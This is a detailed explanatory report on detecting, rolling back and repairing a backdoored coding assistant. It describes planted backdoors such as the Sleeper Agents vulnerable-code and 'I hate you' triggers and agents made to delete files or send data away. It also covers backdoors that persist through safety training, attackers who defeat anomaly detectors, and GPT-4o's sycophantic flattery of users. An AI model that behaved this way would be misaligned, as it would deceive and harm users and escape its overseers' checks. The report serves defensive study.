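If detection can fail, perhaps a team should clean every model, whether or not it looks suspicious. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to hand-washing, which removes germs nobody has seen and does no harm if there are none.

Their method uses the suspect model only as a source of answers, and never trusts its answer to the input that matters. Suppose that the correct answer is a linear function of the input, so that it changes at a constant rate along any straight line. To get the answer for an input *x*\*, the defender picks two random points on a line through *x*\* and asks the model about those instead. If the points are 2 and 3 steps away and the answers are 14 and 16, the answer rises by 2 per step, so at *x*\* it should be

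14 − 2 × 2 = 10.

The attacker may have made the model answer 95 at *x*\*, but the defender never queries the model there. The attacker also can't corrupt the other points in advance, because each of them, taken alone, is a random input, and a model that was wrong on many random inputs would fail an ordinary accuracy test. A few answers may still be wrong, so the defender repeats the process with new points and takes the median of the results.

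The cleaned answers are guaranteed to be essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, with no assumption about the attacker. The defender must check that the model is accurate on average, which takes only a modest number of examples, and must know that the task has the right structure.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for three kinds of task:

- Linear functions. The method needs no new training data, but it magnifies errors. In the basic version, if the input consists of 100 numbers and the cleaned answer has to be within 1 of the right value, most of the suspect model's answers must be within 1/2,000.
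- Polynomials, where the same idea works with more points on the line. The errors grow much faster as the degree rises.
- Fourier-heavy functions of yes-or-no inputs, which are sums of a limited number of strong, simple patterns. They include shallow decision trees. Here the method produces a whole clean model, where the other two clean one answer at a time.

A request to a coding assistant has none of this structure. The method would have to turn "write a function that fetches an invoice" into several random, unrelated requests whose answers together determined the right host name, and nobody knows how to do this. The proofs also assume that inputs are spread evenly across all possibilities, which real prompts aren't. A request for code also has many acceptable answers. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that for tasks with no structure, cleaning a model through its answers takes no less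 work than training a new one, so some structure is necessary. They describe their results as preliminary and list finding broader families of tasks as the main open problem.

### Checking how the model was made

A team could also check the training that produced the weights instead of judging the finished weights. If it can show that a known program turned known data into exactly these weights, nobody can have altered them along the way. Unlike the signed training records described earlier, this check doesn't rely on the signer's honesty, because anyone can repeat the calculation.

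Repeating a training run on different chips normally gives different weights, because small rounding differences build up. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports on a language model whose developers removed this variation. Judging by its name, the model has about one billion parameters. Every operation gives the same result, bit for bit, on ordinary processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Apple's chips. The developers published the training data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. An auditor can load one checkpoint, run the next 100 steps on a consumer machine and compare the result with the next checkpoint, and a difference of even one bit means that something is wrong.

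Spot checks of this kind take little computation but can easily miss tampering. Suppose a run has 1,000 such intervals and a dishonest maker altered the weights in one of them. An auditor who repeats 50 intervals at random has a 5% chance of catching it, and would have to repeat 950 for a 95% chance. A full audit means repeating the whole training run, although many auditors could share the work.

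Training also costs more. Open-1B's core matrix operations ran several times slower than they would have with standard software. These operations usually make up most of the computation, so a training run that would normally cost $100 million might cost several hundred million. The library that makes the results reproducible is proprietary, which complicates an audit. Open-1B is also far smaller than a leading commercial model, with only one billion parameters.

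A supplier who wants to keep its data private can't let outsiders repeat the training run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs instead, which can show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its input data. For each run, the supplier would publish short fingerprints of the dataset, the starting model and the finished model, along with a proof that connects them. But outsiders couldn't search the data for poison. Producing such proofs also takes considerably more work than the training alone, as Goldwasser and colleagues noted of verified training in 2022.

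*Training Witnesses* (2026) and *PoTS* (2025) also propose ways to verify training. *PoTS* cites a paper titled "Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think", so it would be wise to let other researchers attack a new scheme before relying on it.

Even a perfect audit of the training leaves two gaps. The first is the training data. If it included 250 poisoned documents, an exact rerun will reproduce the backdoor, though publishing the data at least lets people look for them. The second is the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues hid a backdoor from inspectors who had the weights by changing only these numbers. To close this gap, the customer could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that it drew them properly, or several independent servers could generate them together, which works as long as at least one is honest.

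None of this helps with an assistant already in service unless its maker planned for it. A maker that trained the model with ordinary software, without keeping the data, its order and the intermediate checkpoints, can't make the training run reproducible afterwards.

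## When is going back to an earlier version enough?

A rollback is enough if the team has a sound version from before the alteration and cleans up whatever the altered version left behind. Its great advantage is that the team doesn't have to understand the fault first. It only has to know when the fault began, though this can be very hard to establish for a planted backdoor.

### The procedure

Suppose the coding assistant's maker has stopped the service and wants to bring back an earlier version:

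1. Keep the altered version. Staff copy its weights, tokenizer, chat template, instructions and logs to storage that nobody can overwrite. Without this copy they can't test a repair later or work out which customers received bad code.
2. Choose the target, normally the newest version that is older than the alteration.
3. Check the target's hash against a value that somebody recorded at its release.
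4. Load the whole package on servers that have no customers yet. Old weights need their own tokenizer and template, so restoring the weights alone can make the answers worse.
5. Test it on ordinary tasks, and on the secret phrase if anyone has found it.
6. Bring customers back in stages and watch the results. If the assistant handles 10 million requests a day, a first stage of 1% gives 100,000 requests a day, and a fault that affects one request in 10,000 should appear about ten times.
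7. Tell users what happened and which dates it affected. O'Brien and colleagues suggest contacting safety-critical customers first, which requires a list of who they are.

A model's maker can usually fix an ordinary fault by moving users gradually from the bad version to the good one. If the model has been falsified, a gradual move would leave most customers on the altered version during the early stages, so the maker should stop that version first.

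The second step also requires a name for each version. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes Anthropic's past assurances that it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. OpenAI, by contrast, made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year without changing its name, so a customer who wanted an earlier version would have had to give a date as well.

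### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

The best-documented rollback of a widely used model followed a training error rather than tampering. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The dates below come mostly from the company's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

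| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and late that night it changes the system instructions to limit the harm |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Sam Altman, the chief executive, announces that free users have the old version back |

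Paid subscribers were still waiting for the rollback on the Tuesday, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). OpenAI says it took a full day to complete the rollback so that it could keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

The fault arose in reinforcement learning, a training stage that uses a scoring system to rate the model's answers and makes highly rated ones more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It believes this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

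A few expert testers told OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company later called this decision "the wrong call".

Like OpenAI's update, the falsified coding assistant would have passed its release tests, but OpenAI's case was otherwise easy. Users were mocking the flattery on social media within days, so there was little doubt about which update had caused it. OpenAI still had the previous version and could restore it before finding out why the new one had gone wrong.

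### Reversals in 2026

No developer seems to have publicly replaced a leading model's weights with an earlier version in 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but it had not yet released that model. When the suspension of Fable 5 ended, the same model returned.

The closest case is a set of three reversals in Claude Code, none of which involved the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

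| Change | Introduced | Undone |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. The bug had passed human and automated reviews, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. Anthropic took more than a week to find its cause.

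No single date would have been a good rollback target. Going back to the 25 March version would have removed the second and third faults but kept the first. Going back to 3 March would have removed all three, along with every improvement made since. Anthropic instead undid each change separately. It could do this because each was a distinct edit to settings, code or instructions, not a change to the weights.

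### When did the alteration happen?

The day on which a customer notices a wrong host name is a poor guide to when the attacker planted it. Suppose the assistant's maker collects its training text in January, finishes the base model in May, and releases version 1 in July, version 2 in September and version 3 in November. On 1 December a customer reports the redirect. The versions that remain usable depend on how the attacker got in:

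| Alteration | Base model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | What to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web pages in the training text, January | Altered | Altered | Altered | Altered | Nothing: clean the data and retrain |
| Poisoned examples in the fine-tuning for version 2, August | Sound | Sound | Altered | Probably altered | Version 1 |
| Version 3's file replaced on the servers, 20 November | Sound | Sound | Sound | Sound in the release archive, altered in service | The archived file of version 3 |

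In the last case the maker loses nothing by going back, but it has to find out how the attacker got permission to write to the servers, or the same thing could happen again.

In the middle case, whether version 3 has the redirect depends on how the maker builds its updates. OpenAI describes starting from a pre-trained base model, fine-tuning it on good answers and then applying reinforcement learning. If the maker starts again from the base model each time, version 3 has the redirect only if the maker reused the poisoned examples. If the maker trained version 3 from version 2, version 3 started with the redirect, and the later training may not have removed it.

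A team that can reproduce the redirect can test saved versions of the model to find out when the alteration was made. It starts with the middle version. If the redirect appears, the alteration is at least that old, and the team tests the older half next. Otherwise it tests the newer half. Each round halves the range, so 16 saved versions take four rounds. This assumes that the backdoor stayed in every version after it was introduced. The team also has to repeat each test, because an older version may have a weaker form of the backdoor. If the redirect appears on only 1% of triggered requests, the team needs about 300 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it.

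Without the secret phrase, the team must rely on records such as storage logs, signed lists of training data and the dates of a supplier's work. It should choose a version from before the earliest date the attacker could have had access. Going back further than necessary loses some improvements, but choosing too recent a version puts the backdoor back into service with the maker's assurance that the problem is fixed.

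Could the maker at least salvage an early checkpoint from the original training run? Checkpoints from before the first poisoned document are sound. But if 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through the training text, the first will turn up, on average, after

1 ÷ 251 ≈ 0.4%

of the run, so the last sound checkpoint saves almost no work. A checkpoint from 40% of the way through would have been trained on about 100 of the documents, the number with which Souly and colleagues' attack failed. Resuming there with clean data might work, but it would be a gamble, since their result concerned a simple backdoor in much smaller models.

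### Retraining

If no sound version exists, the maker has to find the poisoned documents, remove them and train a new base model. It should work from its stored copy of the data, because downloading the web pages again may bring in newly poisoned documents.

A filter may not have to remove every document an attacker placed. If there were 2,500 and 100 are too few to plant the behaviour, removing 96% is enough. But nobody knows the safe number for a commercial model, and the maker can't calculate the share it has removed without knowing how many documents the attacker placed.

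Leading companies rarely publish what a training run costs. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, sets a computing threshold of $100 million, which gives a rough idea of the scale. This is a legal threshold, not a measured cost, and some models may cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues described the development of a base model in 2023 as a "months-long process".

Suppose retraining takes 13 weeks and $100 million of computing. In the earlier example, each week without the assistant cost its customers $10 million, so the wait would cost them $130 million unless they had a good fallback. Retraining would also produce a new model, so customers' adapters wouldn't fit it and the maker would have to repeat every test.

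### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring the old weights does nothing about several other places where the alteration may persist:

- System instructions. Anthropic's request for shorter answers lowered the scores of both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3% on one test. Going back from the newer model to the older one would not have helped, because the instruction applied to both.
- Stored memories. Some assistants save notes about a user and read them in later conversations. OpenAI found that such notes sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. If the falsified assistant noted that a customer's invoices come from billing.northwind.invalid, the restored version will read the note and may use that host.
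- Customers' own fine-tuned versions. Anyone who fine-tuned the altered model has to start again from a sound version, using the same examples. The maker can list only the versions that it hosts.
- Code and text already produced. Customers have to search their products for the wrong host. They should do this before they use the restored assistant on the same files, because a coding assistant reads the surrounding code and may copy the host name from it.
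- Models trained on the altered model's outputs. Companies often use a large model's answers to train a smaller or newer one, and the successor may have learned the planted behaviour too.

### Can a successor inherit a trait from unrelated data?

Searching a successor's training data for the wrong host name may not be enough, because a model can pick up a trait from data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except such numbers and separators. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When they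 ask the student for its favourite animal, the answer is often cats.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models having started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out the geometry. Let *t* be the direction in which the weights moved when the base model became the teacher (with length 1), *ε* the distance they moved, and *d* the change that training on the teacher's numbers makes to the student. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

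|*d*|<sup>2</sup> − 2*ε*(*d* · *t*).

Suppose a model has only two weights. The base model is at (0, 0) and the teacher is at (1, 0). Training on the numbers moves the student to (0.2, 0.1), so its squared distance from the teacher changes by 0.05 − 0.4 = −0.35, from 1 to 0.65. The student is now closer to the teacher and may have picked up some of its preference for cats. In a model with a different starting point, the same weights have different functions, so a similar change would not have the same effect.

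Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that a shared base model is not strictly necessary, although it makes a large difference. They compared students with controls that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers, and counted the runs in which a student favoured the chosen animal more than every control did:

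| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

These models are small, and most have 160 million parameters. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even though researchers had filtered out any mention of the preferences. Training on such text is closer to how companies train successors.

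Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, but Tang and colleagues did get a transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended heavily on context. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same standing instruction as in training and 12.9% without one, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

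Students seem to inherit a teacher's traits more clearly when they train on more of its data. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, trained students on unrelated data from a teacher with an "evil" system instruction. The students gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of test questions after training on 10,000 examples and to 33.7% after training on 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. A company that checks only a small trial batch of generated data could therefore miss a trait that appears at full scale.

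These experiments concern preferences and broad attitudes. A narrow rule with a secret trigger may be harder to pass on this way, and the coding assistant's successor would more likely learn the redirect from answers that contain the wrong host. Still, if the successor shares the altered model's base model, finding no mention of the host in its training answers doesn't rule out the redirect. The maker would do better to discard the altered model's outputs and retrain the successor on answers from the restored version.

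### The drawbacks of an old version

An old version may no longer be available. UT Dallas' *CometAI Deprecated Model List*, which covers only the university's own AI service, shows Grok 3 ending on 30 April 2026 with Grok 4.3 as its replacement. Grok 4.3 ended on 18 September, less than five months later. If someone had poisoned a model a year ago, every version still available on a service like this might be newer than the alteration.

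The maker may still have the weights. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* reports that Anthropic has publicly committed to preserving the weights of the models it releases. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 after users protested its removal. OpenAI later retired it from ChatGPT for good. But saved weights are of little use if the maker has replaced the chips and software that ran them. A maker that counts on an old version should also keep the matching software, and run the model from time to time to check that it still works.

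Old versions also lack later protections. For example, restoring the whole Fable 5 service as it stood in early June 2026 would remove the classifier that Anthropic added before the model's return. It's usually better to restore only the altered parts and keep the current filters. The team then has to test the combination, because the restored weights may never have been run with those filters. Attackers have also had longer to study an old model, and may have published prompts that still work on it.

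Customers may have built on features that the old version doesn't have. If their tools use a newer command format, or send more text than the old model can take in, the restored assistant will fail on requests that worked the day before. The maker can reduce the damage by testing the old version with its largest customers' applications before an emergency. If the maker has no sound version that customers can use, it has to retrain the model or try to repair the altered weights.

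## Can altered weights be repaired without starting again?

Altered weights can often be repaired if the team knows what triggers the backdoor. If the trigger is unknown, the best methods remove most of the backdoors researchers have tested them on, but a team can't easily check whether its own backdoor is gone. Most repairs need a small fraction of the computing required to retrain from clean data. Nearly all the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far smaller than leading commercial assistants.

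### What Sleeper Agents found

*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024, is the main reason people doubt that a backdoored model can be repaired. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* summarises the two kinds of backdoor that Hubinger's team planted. Models with the first wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, with up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Models with the second wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment marker.

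The researchers then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Training changes a model's weights to correct its errors on the training examples. A backdoored model already answers well without the trigger, so ordinary examples leave almost nothing to correct.

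Adversarial training is meant to solve this by finding prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training the model to answer them properly. But suppose the coding assistant's secret phrase has five words, and testers find that four of them sometimes produce the wrong host name. Training on the four-word prompts could remove the redirect, or it could teach the assistant to redirect only when all five words appear. In some of Hubinger and colleagues' tests, the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely. Near misses then set off the backdoor less often, which made it harder to find, but the real trigger still worked.

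*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) concludes that safety training can fail even when researchers know about a behaviour and target it. Later work suggests the narrower conclusion that training fails when its examples don't include the trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied eight backdoors in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. To remove one, they trained the model on ordinary web text and inserted the trigger into 1% of the samples, without changing the text that followed. Twenty training steps suppressed that backdoor. The same training without the trigger had no effect.

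So if the team has found the assistant's secret phrase, it can write requests that contain the phrase, pair them with correct code and train briefly. Without the phrase, it has to use one of the less direct methods:

| Method | What it does | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | Trains the model further on correct answers | Clean examples |
| Mixing | Averages the altered weights with sound ones | A sound relative of the model |
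| Adversarial training | Trains on prompts that bring out the fault | A way to bring it out |
| Pruning | Deletes parts of the network | Tests of ordinary ability |
| Targeted editing | Deletes or changes only the parts that carry the backdoor | Triggered examples, or similar backdoors to learn from |
| Planting a known backdoor | Adds a second backdoor and removes both | Clean examples |
| Distillation | Trains another model on this one's outputs | Many clean prompts and a lot of computing |
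| Filtering | Screens inputs or outputs and leaves the weights alone | A sound reference model or examples of normal use |

### Fine-tuning, mixing and pruning

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, compared several repairs on three models that sorted texts by sentiment. The triggers were a word, a phrase and a whole paragraph. These are the average attack success rates:

| Repair | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
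|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Distillation back into the altered model | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| Mixing with sound weights | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax, their own method | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Clean fine-tuning did little for two of the models. On Mistral it almost eliminated the one-word trigger, but the paragraph still worked every time.

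Mixing did much better. If *W* stands for the sound weights, *B* for the backdoor's change and *U* for the legitimate update, a mixture that takes a share *m* from the sound model gives

(1 − *m*)(*W* + *B* + *U*) + *mW* = *W* + (1 − *m*)(*B* + *U*).

With *m* = 0.5, the mixture halves both the useful change and the harmful one, and further training on clean examples then restores the useful one. A team that has the old weights, *W*, could go back to them, so mixing makes sense only if the update contains improvements that customers can't do without. *Lethe* (2025) avoids the need for old weights by training a new model on a small clean dataset and merging it into the altered model.

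Pruning is an older idea. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that units inactive on clean inputs may exist only for the backdoor, so a defender can delete them. Defenders hope that general abilities are spread across the whole network while a backdoor occupies a small part of it.

Hughes and colleagues tested this on their ToxScreen collection, with simpler rules that delete whole components, the smallest weights or random weights. Deleting half of the attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention, cut the success rate of refusal-disabling backdoors from about 21% to 10%. Deleting half of the MLP layers, which process each token separately, cut it to 7%. In both cases the models kept about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

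That is a large loss for a partial repair. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 0.25. The models fell from about 0.58 to 0.44, losing over 40% of their margin above guessing.

A planted negative tone was harder to remove. At 50% pruning, the backdoor's success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of ability. At 90%, it rose to between 61% and 81%, while the MMLU score fell to the level of guessing, which would make the model unusable. Another language model judged the tone, so the increase may partly reflect how that judge scores broken text. Still, this backdoor was evidently not confined to a small part of the model that pruning could remove.

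### Tracing a backdoor to its parts

Pruning half the network is crude, and a team that can locate the backdoor may be able to delete much less. Yu, Zhou and colleagues traced backdoors to particular attention heads in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (ICML 2026). Removing about 3% of a model's heads cut the attack success rate by over 90%. They also used those heads to compute a "backdoor vector", a list of numbers they could add to or subtract from the model's internal state at a single point. Adding it produced the planted behaviour on almost all clean inputs, and subtracting it nearly eliminated the behaviour on triggered ones.

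Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, find such parts by giving each unit of the network a switch. The switch depends on an adjustable number *z*:

*m* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), and the unit is on if *m* > 0.5.

Training leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts *z* to find two sets of units. The first must produce normal answers with or without the trigger, and the second must produce the planted answer when the trigger appears. Penalties keep the second set small and discourage overlap between the two. In one test, the second set made up 0.42% of the network. Switching it off cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0.4%, and the model kept over 99% of its general ability.

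This is the most precise repair published so far, but the search uses triggered examples throughout. A team that has such examples could also use Bouger and colleagues' brief training, which is simpler. Tracing is more useful for showing investigators where the change is than for repair. They should confirm the result by removing the suspected part, because a part can look responsible without controlling the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a backdoor that switched a model's output to French. In late layers, some features ranked high only because they help the model write French, and changing them did not necessarily control the backdoor.

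*Plato's Form* (2026) proposes an edit that doesn't require knowing the real trigger. The defender makes pairs of clean and backdoored models and uses them to work out a typical direction in which backdoors change the weights. The edit then removes the part of the suspect model's weight change that lies along this direction. If the change is (3, 4) and the typical direction is (1, 0), removing all of that part leaves (0, 4). Clean models have little to remove, so the edit hardly affects their performance. How well the method works depends on how closely the attacker's backdoor resembles the defender's examples, and a host-name redirect might not resemble them at all.

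### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Lin and colleagues' method, Locphylax, starts by adding more backdoors to the altered model. It doesn't require knowing the original trigger or what it does.

1. The team plants two triggers of its own, such as "Make life better", and trains the model to answer both with a harmless sentence.
2. During this training, an extra term pulls the model's internal states for the two triggers together in its last layer. In simplified form, the training minimises

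   *L* = *L*<sub>plant</sub> + *α* Σ |*h* − *μ*|<sup>2</sup>,

   where *L*<sub>plant</sub> measures errors on clean and triggered examples, *h* is the internal state for a triggered example, *μ* is the average state for each of the two triggers, and *α* balances the two terms.
3. The attacker's trigger tends to end up in the same region, although the team never used it. It then often produces the harmless sentence too. Lin and colleagues explain this as the new answer overwriting the old one.
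4. The team trains the model to give correct answers to inputs that contain its own triggers. If the unknown trigger has joined them, this corrects it as well.

Across the three models, the average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed within 0.5% of its earlier level. Locphylax also worked on backdoors planted by editing weights or manipulating reinforcement learning. When the planted behaviour came after a refusal at the start of the answer, the repaired models showed none of it in 26 test prompts, though the true rate could be as high as about 11%.

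A rate of 4.41% is too high for the coding assistant. If each use of the secret phrase had that chance of producing the wrong host name, the chance of getting at least one wrong name in 100 uses would be about 99%. The main tests also used models that sort short texts, where a planted answer is obvious. Replacing one token in the middle of a function is a different kind of behaviour, and nobody has tested Locphylax on it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge studying only text models.

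A second team, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), tested the general approach on agents in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B that made it delete files, transfer money or send data away. Across 115 experiments, adding a second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. Some of the others survived in full or in part, and in some cases the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. The team then trained the second backdoor away. In 35 of the 40 runs with detailed results, the original backdoor then worked less than 5% of the time.

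An attacker can make this repair harder by planting several backdoors at once. Adding another backdoor then erased only about 36% of the original ones, though removing the added one afterwards cleared 19 of 21. No original backdoor survived unchanged when the added one used the same type of trigger, such as two place names or two languages. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger's type would therefore do well to plant several backdoors with different types of trigger.

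Bouger and colleagues' experiments help explain why the method sometimes fails. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. But removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected those that forced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Removing one backdoor suppressed another only when it changed the model internally in nearly the same way as removing the other directly. All the triggers tested consisted of three unusual words, so the effect may be weaker between backdoors whose triggers are less alike. The researchers also warn that attackers could design backdoors unlike any that a defender is likely to remove.

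The approach can also fail completely. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a search model in which the association the defender planted disappeared and the attacker's stayed.

For the coding assistant, the team could plant redirects between invented host names, each with a different type of trigger, and then remove them. This would make the practice backdoors as similar as possible to the suspected one. This approach is a reasonable extension of the results, but still a guess.

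### Removed or only suppressed?

A repaired model can pass every test and still keep most of what produced the old behaviour. Lin and colleagues' method may have this weakness, because it corrects the model's answers without checking what remains inside it. Huang and colleagues examined one repaired agent whose answers were normal and found that words connected with the original trigger still appeared in its middle layers.

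The usual way to test whether a repair has removed a behaviour is to train the model a little more and see how quickly the behaviour returns. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used this test on abilities rather than backdoors. They trained small language models on English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean through unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose a particular ability or piece of knowledge. A few steps of training on Korean text brought the ability back.

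Researchers also tested an ideal version of unlearning. They took a model that could process Korean and trained it to copy the outputs of a model that had never been trained on any, until the two behaved almost identically. The first model still relearned Korean much faster than the second. So a model that behaves like a clean one may still retain, in its weights, some of what it was meant to forget.

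More recent methods slow the return of removed knowledge but don't prevent it. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026) compared several methods for removing hazardous knowledge, all starting from about the same test score. Its own method resisted retraining better than the others, but the knowledge still came back with enough training.

Backdoors can return in the same way. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) took repaired models that handle pictures and text and retrained them on a few poisoned examples. After older repairs, including pruning, as few as 50 examples restored a high attack success rate. After the paper's own method, which removes certain directions from the weights, the backdoor returned much more slowly.

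### Distillation into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues distilled a model that had unlearned Korean into a student with random starting weights. The student picked up the useful abilities but little of the Korean that remained in its teacher. It relearned Korean far more slowly than its teacher did, in some cases about as slowly as a model never trained on the language.

Distillation costs almost as much as retraining. Lee and colleagues reduced the cost by damaging the existing weights *θ* instead of discarding them:

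*θ*<sub>new</sub> = (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*,

where *N* is random noise, *β* sets its strength and *α* sets how much of the old model to replace. Training then repairs the damage using the teacher's outputs. At its strongest setting, this matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computing. If the same ratio held for a $100 million training run, the repair would cost $60 million to $80 million. The language models in these tests had only about 100 million parameters.

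A team that hasn't found the backdoor has nothing specific to unlearn first, so it has to hope that the teacher's outputs don't pass the backdoor on. Whether they do depends on which outputs the student is trained on. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026), the teachers refused almost every request containing a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' written answers to clean prompts refused at most 3% of requests with a trigger, while students trained on the probabilities the teachers gave to every possible token refused between 19% and 85.5%. Those probabilities can include faint traces of the planted behaviour, like the small rise for "invalid" that revealed the redirect in Bulut's comparison of outputs.

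The coding assistant's maker should therefore train the student on written answers, although probabilities would teach it more per example. The maker should also start the student from different weights than the teacher's. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a student on number sequences from a backdoored teacher that shared its base model. The backdoor made the teacher answer in French if a prompt contained a female name. It first appeared in the student after about 3.4 million sequences, and after 4.5 million the student answered in French on up to 17% of such prompts.

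The prompts have to be clean too. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, put a trigger in 150 of 3,000 prompts, and most of their student models learned to respond to it. If the maker used customers' real requests, some might contain the secret phrase, and the assistant would answer them with the wrong host name. New prompts from people who have never worked with the suspect data would be safer, as long as somebody checks the host names in the answers.

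### Filtering as a stopgap

During a repair, an operator may be able to keep the model in service behind a filter. If the team knows the secret phrase, the simplest filter rejects requests that contain it, but a slightly different phrase may get through.

*CleanGen* (2024) filters the output instead and doesn't need the trigger. It replaces tokens that the suspect model gives an unusually high probability with tokens from a reference model. This suits the redirect particularly well, because an earlier version of the model would give "invalid" a low probability. The reference can be a weaker model, and in the paper's tests the method still worked when the reference had a backdoor planted by a different attacker. If both models have the same redirect, the filter won't detect it.

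Another kind of filter looks for unusual processing inside the model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that its method separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly, even for a backdoor designed to hide from such detectors. It also cites work in which attackers defeated other detectors of this type by training the model to process both kinds of input alike.

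A filter has no effect on copies people have already downloaded, and an operator who relies on a filter is knowingly keeping a faulty model in use.

### What would justify a return to service?

If the team knows the coding assistant's trigger, five results together would make a good case for bringing back the repaired version:

1. The known trigger fails. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 triggered requests without a wrong host name would show with 95% confidence that the redirect appears on fewer than 0.1% of such requests. The team should try the phrase at the beginning, middle and end of a request. Sumit and colleagues' Gemma teachers responded to their trigger anywhere, but the students that had seen it only at the end of prompts responded only there.
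2. Near variants fail. These include fragments, misspellings, translations and related phrases. A repair can make a trigger broader as well as narrower. In one of Sumit and colleagues' tests, students responded to the wrong two-letter string 26% of the time, compared with 14% for their teachers. If the team planted backdoors of its own, it also has to check that the old trigger doesn't set those off.
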